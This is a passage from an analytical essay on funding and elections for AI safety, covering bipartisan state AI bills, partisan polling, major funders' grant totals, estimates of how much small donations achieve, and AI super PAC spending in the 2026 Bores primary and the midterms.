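Jacobson and colleagues also followed four AI bills that became law between 2019 and 2022. Idaho's bill concerned algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. It originally required proof that the algorithms were free of bias, but legislators disagreed about whether they were biased. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a rule opening the algorithms to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the algorithms threatened, was central to drafting it.

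Members of both parties supported a 2019 Illinois law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race.

Colorado's 2021 bill on racial discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations had opposed it or asked for radical changes, and no academics testified. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses testified against it.

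Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when AI seems to pose a new problem, such as secret algorithms, than when it becomes part of an old dispute, such as the one over racial bias. This is plausible, but the bills also differed in who testified and which industries stood to lose. They studied only bills that passed, so they would have missed any that appealed to both parties and still failed. None of the four bills dealt with catastrophic risk.

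They also warn that the agreement may be shallow. Republicans may accept a disclosure rule to avoid stronger regulation, while Democrats may see it as a first step towards it. Campaigners who settle for a law like SB-53, without outside audits, are counting on stronger regulation to follow.

### Whether AI safety is becoming a Democratic cause

The 2026 candidates best known for AI safety laws were Democrats: Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Democratic voters are also more worried about AI than Republican voters. In the Pew survey, 54% of people supporting Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those supporting Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP poll thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

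Data centres may be widening the partisan divide. In a July 2026 poll reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed having a data centre within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Donald Trump's, and opposition had grown faster among Democrats. In the August survey in Talking Points Memo, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is only a correlation, and people may have adopted the position of a candidate they already liked.

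But AI is not yet one of the most partisan issues. Pew's 20-point gap is the ninth largest of the 16, compared with a 51-point gap on the environment and climate. Neither party has a clear lead on AI. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Three months earlier, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on handling AI by 51% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error.

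Some Republicans and conservative groups also want rules on AI. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that all but one Republican senator opposed a ban on state AI laws in 2025. He also quoted Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and child-safety campaigners who worry about AI. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, and Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, endorsed state AI regulation.

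Polarisation would hurt federal legislation most. California can pass an AI law with Democratic votes alone, but Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", can veto any federal bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a bill that only Democrats support has almost no chance before then.

Nobody has measured how much a donation to a Democrat increases Republican opposition to AI safety. One person's gift can hardly matter, though a movement that funded only Democrats might. Refusing to help any Democrat would mean abandoning many of the people who write AI safety laws, which seems worse than accepting a risk of unknown size. Campaigners can reduce the risk by looking for Republican candidates to support and by asking Republicans who are worried about AI to contact their own representatives, who have more reason to listen to them than to a Democratic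 activist.

### From concern to action

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told AP that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Survey questions about worry don't distinguish people like him from those who phone a senator every week.

People do act on their concern when they can vote on an issue directly. In 2026 voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo. When choosing between candidates, voters have to weigh AI against the economy, immigration and other issues. Pollsters could better measure how much AI affects that choice by asking voters whether they would still have chosen the same candidate if the two had swapped positions on AI. They could also ask whether respondents had ever contacted a legislator about AI, although only an experiment like the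 one in Michigan could show whether the legislator listened.

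## What donations have paid for, and where small gifts still count

A donation to a research or training group pays for work that doesn't depend on a legislator's response. Funding records show fairly well who received how much, but there is less evidence of what the work achieved. That evidence is mostly counts of researchers trained or videos watched, which don't show whether AI developers changed what they do.

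### Who paid in 2025 and 2026

One funder, Coefficient Giving, supplies most of the money. Its funds come mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

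Coefficient Giving's figures in the table come from that post. The others come mostly from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies heavily on estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
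| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $34 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new fund | None | $20 million |
| Manifund, an open funding website | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact, a training group | None | $4 million |

These rows add up to about $490 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders also give to each other. The 2026 total is especially uncertain. The bulletin reached Longview's $350 million by doubling the figure for the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess that includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

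The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. About 86% of its 2025 money, or roughly $30 million, went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

Some of the new money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has a fund of over $10 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that projects were chosen from more than 100 proposals. One grant went to SecureBio to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Such tests are useful, but a group that depends on this money may hesitate to criticise the companies behind it.

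Gifts from AI company staff are the hardest to count, because individuals do not have to publish what they give to charities. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a "potential wave" of new donors but says nobody knows how much money will arrive or when.

### How a large funder changes the value of a small gift

Suppose a small donor gives a dollar to a research group. There is a probability q that a large funder would otherwise have supplied that dollar. Call the good it does at the group v, and the good the large funder does with the dollar it saves w. The gift is then worth

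(1 − q) × v + q × w

If v is 1, w is 0.5 and q is 0.2, the gift is worth 0.9. If a large funder then takes an interest in the group and q rises to 0.9, the same gift is worth 0.55, because it now mostly saves the large funder money, even though the group is as good as before.

How much this matters depends on w. A funder with other good projects waiting will use the saved dollar well. But Coefficient Giving is still short of staff, so a dollar it saves may go unspent for a while, which makes w small. The staff shortage also leads it to overlook some groups, and q is low for those.

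New money also lowers the value of the next dollar for the field as a whole. In the logarithmic model used earlier to compare research with advocacy, a rise in spending from $490 million to $1.8 billion cuts the value of the next dollar by almost three-quarters, if nothing else changes. Other things have probably changed, though, since Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to plan for more computing power and higher salaries, which gives them more ways to use money. It also argues that money received now is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

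A small gift can add little to a group that Coefficient Giving already funds heavily. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A $1,000 donation to Epoch adds about 0.004% to what Coefficient Giving gives Epoch each year.

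### Where small donors may still have an advantage

Small gifts are most promising when they fund very small projects. The bulletin lists about 70 staff working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. To give away $1 billion in a year, they each have to grant an average of about $14 million, or $57,000 per working day. At that rate, a $10,000 request isn't worth a day of their time, however good it is. Coefficient Giving's public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million on the bulletin's figures, and Manifund's averaged about $26,000.

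AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme that introduces people to AI safety research, nearly closed around the start of 2024. Its organisers wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that one donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered a total of $7,000 on Manifund. If they raised another $21,000 there, they might be able to run a minimal camp the next year. Otherwise, the $7,000 would go back to the donors. A $2,000 gift was about a fourteenth of the $28,000 they needed on Manifund, but falling short by that amount could have lost them the rest. The camp survived, and in 2025 SFF recommended $200,000 for it.

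Small donors' speed is less of an advantage than it used to be. Established funders have often taken months to decide, but Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, though, and an unknown applicant may still wait much longer. BlueDot and Manifund now also make small grants quickly. A private donor has the clearest advantage when they know the applicant and the money is needed within a week.

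Work that major funders have declined is riskier to support, but funders sometimes decline because they disagree with a group's strategy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists how much each of three panels of evaluators recommended, after assessing many of the same applications. One panel recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Another recommended $46,000, and the third recommended nothing. A donor who agrees with MIRI need not treat the third panel's refusal as proof of poor work.

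Some projects that every funder has refused have problems an outsider can't see, such as a founder who treats staff badly. Donors who pick from the refused projects will tend to choose the ones they overrate. It helps to ask the applicant who declined and why, and then to check with the funder.

Lobbying groups are a special case, since tax rules make it difficult for private foundations to pay for lobbying. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists how its evaluators would have distributed another $15 million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), would have received $840,000, the third-largest share. Funding grew in 2026, but most of the new money is in institutions that face the same restrictions on lobbying.

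Organisations also want independence from any one funder, which is a good reason for many people to give to a small group. If a group with a yearly budget of $300,000 lost its main funder, 100 gifts of $1,000 would cover four months of its costs. Independence is a weak reason to give to Epoch, which would need about 227 such gifts to replace 1% of its yearly grant from Coefficient Giving.

Small donors have an advantage when giving to candidates because the law caps how much each donor can give. An engineer who gave a federal candidate the $3,500 maximum for an election gave as much as a billionaire was allowed to.

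### The AI Futures Project's appeal

The AI Futures Project's public appeal in 2025 shows how quickly a funding gap can close. The group published *AI 2027* in April and asked for donations on Manifund. It wanted $1.9 million to continue its work until the end of 2026 without hiring, or $4.7 million to make five job offers as well (AI Futures Project, 2025). Each extra researcher would have cost about $560,000 over some 20 months, close to Forethought's price per staff-year.

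Among the small donors who responded, one gave $100 and then another $102 in July. Neel Nanda, who could direct other people's money through Manifund, praised *AI 2027* but made only a token gift because he did not think he had a particular advantage in funding it. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, also gave a small sum of his own. He expected large funders to support the project amply, but thought independent gifts would diversify its funding.

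Chen was right. By September the project had $4.49 million, with $1.44 million from SFF and $3.05 million from private donors. That was 96% of the larger target, and the project announced that it had closed most of its funding gap. SFF had also promised to match the next $500,000 in donations.

The $102 gift may have changed very little. If the large donors were giving until the project reached its target, the gift saved them $102. If they had already decided how much to give, it added $102 to a project that was almost fully funded. Early small gifts might have encouraged the large donors, but nothing in the record suggests that this one did.

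For a donor who arrived in September, the match meant that a $1,000 gift would bring in $2,000. But the project was only $210,000 short of its larger target, and the match could have brought in $1 million. If SFF's evaluators had had another $5 million to distribute, they would have given the project $20,000, compared with $220,000 for METR and $780,000 for SecureBio. The evaluators assumed that the matched donations would arrive, so their $20,000 figure understates the value of the first few. Even so, a donor without strong views about forecasting would probably have done better to give to METR.

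The project also offered some evidence of results in its appeal. It had run about 35 exercises in which players act out an AI crisis, and two participants said the exercise had led them to shift their career path. If both did, that is a good return, but the project did not follow up with the other participants or compare players with similar people who had never played.

### Four ways to give

A person with $1,000 can give it directly, hand it to a fund, enter a donor lottery or look for a donation match. The tax column describes US rules.

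| Way to give | Information | Speed | Tax | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | Whatever the donor can find out | Immediate | Deductible if the group is a 501(c)(3) | The donor may know the staff |
| Expert-run fund | Grantmakers can see private plans and budgets | Days to months | Deductible if the fund is a 501(c)(3) | Grantmakers often know the applicants |
| Donor lottery | The winner can justify weeks of research | Slow, since everyone waits for the draw | Usually deductible on entry, for losers too | The winner may favour friends |
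| Matching | The matching funder has already vetted the group | Immediate, within the funder's deadline | As for a direct gift | The funder steers other people's money |

Funds suit donors who have no contacts in the field. Manifund publishes its projects and can pay within days. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects grants of $5,000 to $200,000, which large funders find hard to assess because they are small. But according to the bulletin, the fund is in a transition that may delay payments, and it has not published a list of its grants for a long time. Donors should ask for a recent list before giving.

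In a donor lottery, people pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it goes. If 100 people put in $1,000 each, everyone has a 1% chance of directing $100,000, so each still directs $1,000 on average. But only the winner has to research where to give. If choosing well takes 40 hours, the group spends 40 hours instead of 4,000, and the winner has a good reason to choose carefully. A large sum also gives the winner more options. The AI Futures Project offers advice to people who want to give more than $200,000, and the campaign group ControlAI has accepted only gifts of at least $100,000. A donor who already knows of a small project that needs $1,000 this month has no reason to enter.

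Matching is worth less than it seems, because the matching funder would usually have spent the money on something else. If a dollar does v at the matched group and w in the funder's next-best use, then a dollar matched one-to-one is worth

v + (v − w)

This is twice v only if the funder would otherwise have wasted the money. If Tallinn would otherwise have given the dollar to an equally good AI group, v and w are equal and the match adds nothing. SFF offered $9.7 million, or 28%, of its 2025 recommendations as matches, at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 times the donation. It said it wanted to make its grantees less dependent on it and to encourage other donors. It rated groups more favorably if they agreed to take some of their money this way, so accepting a match is also weak evidence that the group expected to find other donors.

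### The cost of a trained researcher

AI Safety Camp commissioned one of the few public attempts to measure what a training programme achieves. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin (2024), of the consultancy Arb Research, looked up 101 people who had attended three earlier camps. Twenty-one had published AI research since the camp but not before it. Holton and Yagudin removed those with earlier research experience, which left eight of the 101 (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

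They assumed that the camp has 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, and that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of it. This gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with a central range of $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, they estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $80,000 to support one researcher for a year.

The result depends mainly on the 5–10% rate. Only 24 of the 249 past participants answered a survey, and four of them called the camp pivotal. If the camp changed only those four careers, the rate is 1.6% and the cost rises to between $37,500 and $187,500. The estimate also leaves out the participants' unpaid time, the salaries the new researchers will need, and the quality of their research, which Holton and Yagudin said they could not measure.

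Fellowships report higher success rates, but they measure something different. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found, in preliminary results, that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites a similar figure from MATS. People who get through such competitive selection would very likely have found work in the field anyway. More than a tenth of the fellows in the first study went on to another fellowship, so two programmes could each count the same person as a success.

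The commenter on Alexander's survey suggested that a place costs $20,000 to $25,000. If that is right and 80% of fellows stay in the field, each one who stays costs about $25,000 to $31,000. But if only one in ten of those who stay would otherwise have left or never joined, each additional researcher costs $250,000 to $310,000. Nobody has measured that share. MATS asked its alumni how much it had helped them, and 123 replied, but it warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that the replies are opinions about cause and effect.

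### The cost of a viewer-minute

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to do for AI safety videos what charity evaluators do for malaria nets. In *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* (2025), they scored channels by

viewer-minutes × audience quality × clarity of the message × agreement with the message / cost

An audience of average people scores 1. The good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience.

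Much of this difference comes from the authors' own ratings. They estimated that Robert Miles, the best-known maker of AI safety videos, had produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar, four times as many as the advertisement. They then gave his audience a multiplier of 12, partly because three people told them they worked in AI safety because of his videos. This raises the figure to as much as 380. The multiplier may be fair, but another judge could choose 3.

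The data were also uncertain. One video maker objected that the study had his TikTok minutes wrong by a factor of ten and had overstated his costs. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the cost figure because weeks of unpaid work still take time that could be spent on something else. Both were describing average costs, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar would buy.

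Dickens questioned the unit, since the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters much less than the first. The TikTok creator made a related argument in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* and proposed counting what viewers do. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video that repeatedly urged people to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. The TikTok creator believes that a more polished video with 1.4 million views produced far fewer emails.

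Counting emails seems better than counting minutes, because experiments have tested whether emails affect votes. But 2,000 emails spread evenly over the 435 US House districts would be fewer than five per district, and some of the viewers live in other countries. That few may have been enough to affect votes in New Hampshire, but congressional offices get far more mail. Counting emails also leaves out slower effects, such as a student who watches a video and changes career three years later.

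### Reasons for scepticism

Funders have published far more about how much they give than about what it achieved. Coefficient Giving describes its spending as a sign that it is finding good opportunities, but how reassuring that is depends on how good its judgement is. Private reviews may contain better evidence, but a small donor cannot read them. Global health charities can compare deaths among people who did and did not receive a treatment, but AI safety has no similar outcome to count.

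The field is also small, so evaluators often know the people they assess. Arb's directors disclosed in their report that they had attended AI Safety Camp and had friends among its alumni. Two of SFF's evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, work at MIRI, which was one of the largest recipients. Their influence on that funding was probably smaller than it looks, because their panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, and nearly all of its $1,607,000 came from a different panel. But the evaluators discussed applications with one another, and outsiders can't know how much that mattered. Excluding everyone with such ties would also exclude many of the people who understand the work.

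The most serious objection is that some of these donations may speed up AI development. A benchmark that shows the public what a model can do also gives developers a target, and a technique that makes a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell. Holton and Yagudin assumed that more safety research is good, but noted that this could be wrong. AI Safety Camp's alumni have taken jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Whether these count as successes or losses depends on whether one thinks safety staff make those companies more careful or help them build faster.

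The two would disagree about the value of a fellowship even if they had perfect data on where its alumni went. A figure such as "80% still work in AI safety" is of little use to either unless it separates jobs at AI developers from jobs elsewhere. Donors can ask a fellowship for that breakdown before they give.

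## Election spending on AI in 2025 and 2026

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the few US laws aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. On October 20, 2025, he announced a run for Congress in Manhattan. The same day, Eric Neyman urged people worried about AI to give Bores the legal maximum of $7,000, and published a calculation of what the money would achieve. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

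Election donors and volunteers try to change who makes the laws. This is only the first step, because a winning candidate still has to persuade other legislators.

### What $7,000 was supposed to buy

The district is so heavily Democratic that whoever wins the Democratic primary takes the seat, so a donation could change the outcome only if Bores would otherwise have narrowly lost the primary. Neyman simulated the vote, assuming that Bores would average 25% and his main rival, Micah Lasher, 35%. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45% of the simulations. At the usual turnout of about 90,000, this gives roughly a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.

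Neyman's rule of thumb was that a campaign can win one more vote in a primary for $100. He admitted that he had no good source for this, and tripled it to $300, partly because advertising in New York is expensive. The cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point was then

(1,000 votes × $300) / 1.6 = about $190,000

He thought early donations were worth more because they help a candidate win endorsements and discourage rivals from entering. He multiplied their value by 2 for the rest of 2025 and by 2.5 on launch day, when campaigns announce how much they have raised. He then took off about 10% because a hostile super PAC would probably spend more against a candidate who raised more. This gave a cost of $85,000 per percentage point on launch day and $105,000 later in the year.

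At those prices, $7,000 raised Bores's chance of winning by 0.08 or 0.07 percentage points. That slightly overstates the effect, because half the gift was for the general election and Bores could not spend it on the primary. That half helped only by making his campaign look strong, which Neyman thought accounted for 50–60% of an early gift's value. With this correction, $7,000 bought about 0.05 to 0.07 points, or between a 1-in-2,000 and a 1-in-1,500 chance of changing the result. Neyman thought Bores had an 80% chance of losing the primary, in which case donors would get the second $3,500 back, so the expected cost was $4,200.

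### From a seat in Congress to lower risk

Neyman guessed that electing Bores would reduce existential risk by 1 in 5,000, or two basis points. By that estimate, each percentage point of win probability was worth 0.02 basis points, so the cost per basis point was $85,000 / 0.02 = $4.25 million on launch day and $5.25 million later in 2025. One reader had seen $100 million per basis point described as a good bet.

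The 1-in-5,000 figure matters as much as the price of a vote but is much harder to check. Neyman hoped that Bores would direct some federal spending to AI safety, improve the wording of AI bills, and sponsor a major safety law once a more favourable president took office. He also included the chance that Bores would later reach a more powerful post, such as a cabinet job. He estimated that $8.5 million, theoretically enough to guarantee victory, could instead create about ten careers in AI governance, which he thought were worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress.

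The two basis points should measure the difference between Bores and whoever would otherwise hold the seat. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. If Lasher does half as much to reduce AI risk as Bores would have done, the cost per basis point doubles to between $8.5 million and $10.5 million. But Bores, unlike Lasher, had made AI safety his first priority.

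### How the estimate changed

Michael Dickens rebuilt the model, replacing most of its single numbers with ranges. He thought its structure was reasonable, but his results were less certain. He estimated a 50% chance that the cost per percentage point was between $36,000 and $380,000, and found that most of the uncertainty came from the price of a vote. He called the early-money multiplier and the discount for hostile spending "completely made up", and suspected that the 10% discount was too low.

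By December, Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation of AI, had named Bores its first target. That month, Neyman estimated that donations to Bores were about 25 times as good as donations to a standard AI safety charity, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover, he estimated around 10 times. The higher figure depends on his view that humanity could keep control of AI and still end up with a much worse future than it might have had.

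In April 2026 Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. He also thought the race was more likely to be close, which makes each vote more valuable, but heavy spending by outside groups had made each vote more expensive to win. He now estimated that a $3,500 donation would win about five votes, at $700 each, and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points.

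| Estimate | Cost per percentage point | Cost per basis point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman, launch day | $85,000 | $4.25 million |
| Neyman, later in 2025 | $105,000 | $5.25 million |
| Dickens, middle half of his range | $36,000–$380,000 | $1.8–19 million |
| Neyman, April 2026 | About $350,000 | About $17.5 million |

The last column assumes throughout that a win was worth two basis points. On that assumption, the rise in price since December would have cut the advantage over a standard charity from 25 times to between seven and eight times, or from 10 times to three for donors who care only about takeover. By then Neyman had come to think that a win would be worth more than that, and he still considered donating to Bores the best option available to donors.

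### The June primary

Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35.0%. Super PACs focused on AI spent about $27 million on the race, or roughly $300 per vote cast if turnout was near 90,000. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* lists the main groups. The first two amounts in the table come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, and the other two come from Transformer.

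| Super PAC | Position | Amount | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.2 million | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | $13.2 million | Public First, a network that wants stronger AI rules |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a crypto executive and Anthropic investor |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety |

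Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. But Lasher also had at least $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring incumbent, Jerry Nadler.

### Which assumptions failed

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, much more than the increase Neyman had allowed for. He had estimated an 80% chance that money raised for Bores would lead the group to spend about $300,000 more, and a 5% chance that it would lead the group to spend about $2 million more.

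How much the attack spending undermines Neyman's model depends on what provoked it. Neyman valued a super PAC's dollar at about a quarter of a dollar donated early, so early donations to Bores would have been useless if each dollar had provoked four dollars of opposing spending. But he expected the industry to spend millions against Bores regardless of what Bores's donors did. AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) attributes the attacks to anger over the RAISE Act. If that is right, most of the $8 million would have been spent anyway, and Neyman's 10% discount may have been close.

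The figure of $300 per vote clearly did not hold. At that rate, the roughly $19 million that super PACs spent for Bores would have won him about 63,000 votes, twice as many as he probably received. Even at $700 per vote, it would have won him 27,000, or most of his total. Early spending in a race may win votes cheaply, but after $20 million of advertising most voters have heard the message several times. Neyman had raised his figure by April, but most of the spending for Bores came later.

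He also treated early fundraising only as an advantage. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that by February, three-quarters of Bores's donations had come from outside New York, many of them from wealthy people concerned about AI safety. Leading the Future then accused him of being "bought and paid for". Large sums from distant donors can help a candidate win endorsements but also put voters off. Nobody has measured which effect was larger for Bores.

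Other parts of the forecast held up well. Bores finished in the top two and received ten percentage points more than Neyman had predicted.

### What one defeat can prove

Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning, implying an 80% chance that he would lose. Suppose a sceptic had given him only a 5% chance of winning, and so a 95% chance of losing. Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally before Bores lost should now favour the sceptic by about 54 to 46.

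The result is an even weaker test of whether donations were worthwhile. At a turnout of 90,000, Bores lost by about 3,700 votes, far more than one donor's gift could have won. Neyman thought there was only a 1.6% chance, or about one in 60, of a loss narrow enough for an extra gift to have mattered. Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate whom many effective altruists backed in 2022, also lost. One of his donors concluded that money had not been the problem, and that candidates should already have won a local election.

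Some of Bores's supporters think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Consistent with this, Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% in November to 31% the day before the election. But Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, so some of Bores's gain probably came from the collapse of other candidates.

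The polls are also inconclusive. In March, a poll for Public First had Bores leading with 20%, while one for Leading the Future had him at 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Lasher, who went on to win, had 6% in the second poll. Independent polls had Bores nine points behind in April and within four in May. Over that period he received national press coverage, Leading the Future attacked him, and other super PACs promoted him, so the polls cannot separate the effects of the three.

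Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians than about this seat. Fairshake, a super PAC for the crypto industry, spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and other politicians took his defeat as a warning. Neyman wrote in April that his contacts in Washington thought the threat was working. But Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from AI companies either. Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the Utah state Senate on the same day. Brown won a Senate seat in November.

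### Who funds the two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and supports a single federal AI law that would override state laws. It has separate arms for Democrats (Think Big) and Republicans (American Mission). According to filings collected by Citation Needed, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in total.

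Public First copied the two-party structure and has close ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and other Anthropic staff gave over $2 million. By the end of September, about 80% of the money raised by its two party arms had come from Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its donors, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

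Scripps News reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's gifts on elections. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Critics suspect that Anthropic supports rules that would help its own business.

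The networks disagree less about policy than their advertising suggests. According to a news report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, both support some guardrails, including protections for children, and disagree mainly about federal preemption. A donor who wants a pause in AI development may find neither satisfactory.

### November's results

In the midterms, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its tally. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

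The higher win rate, 85% compared with 59%, mostly reflects the choice of candidates. The network's effect depends on how many of the winners needed its help. If 40 of 48 candidates ran in seats that their party wins 98% of the time, about 39 of those 40 would win without any help, so the network could win over 80% of its races without changing any result.

Leading the Future favoured safe seats in the general election. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores's race. Shortly before the election, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Concentrating on primaries makes sense because campaign contact persuades more voters in primaries than in general elections.

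Leading the Future did badly in the close races. Its largest expenditure was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, who both lost. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that favours regulation, spent more than $1 million against the Montana candidate, Aaron Flint (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

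Public First also lost close races. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican arm spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and another $740,000 opposing one of his Republican rivals. Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat. Leading the Future had spent over $300,000 on Moskowitz during the primaries. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports, from a Fortune tally, that Republicans backed by either network lost in most of the closest races. The national swing to the Democrats may explain much of this.

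The most important results for AI safety are probably the victories of Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws and had help from Public First. In October 2025 Neyman considered Wiener nearly as good a recipient as Bores, so a donor who gave to both backed one winner. Public First also spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who beat a progressive challenger in her primary. The money may have been decisive if her win was narrow, as NDTV Profit describes it, but Miller and colleagues write that she "sailed" to victory.

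Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida before he publicly supported state AI rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, who received $1.1 million in support, now wants federal guardrails. But the network may still benefit from access to such politicians, since blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one.

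Leading the Future also lost some supporters. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The network still had just over $20 million after the election and plans to spend in 2028.

### Why the published totals differ

Published estimates of each network's size vary by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they count different things. In April 2026, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported Leading the Future's claim that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

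| What the figure covers | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising reported outside the tracker | Over $140 million (Axios); $125 million (Scripps News) | $80 million (Scripps News) |
| Money raised by its federal super PACs | $80.8 million (Citation Needed) | $29.2 million for the two party arms (Transformer) |
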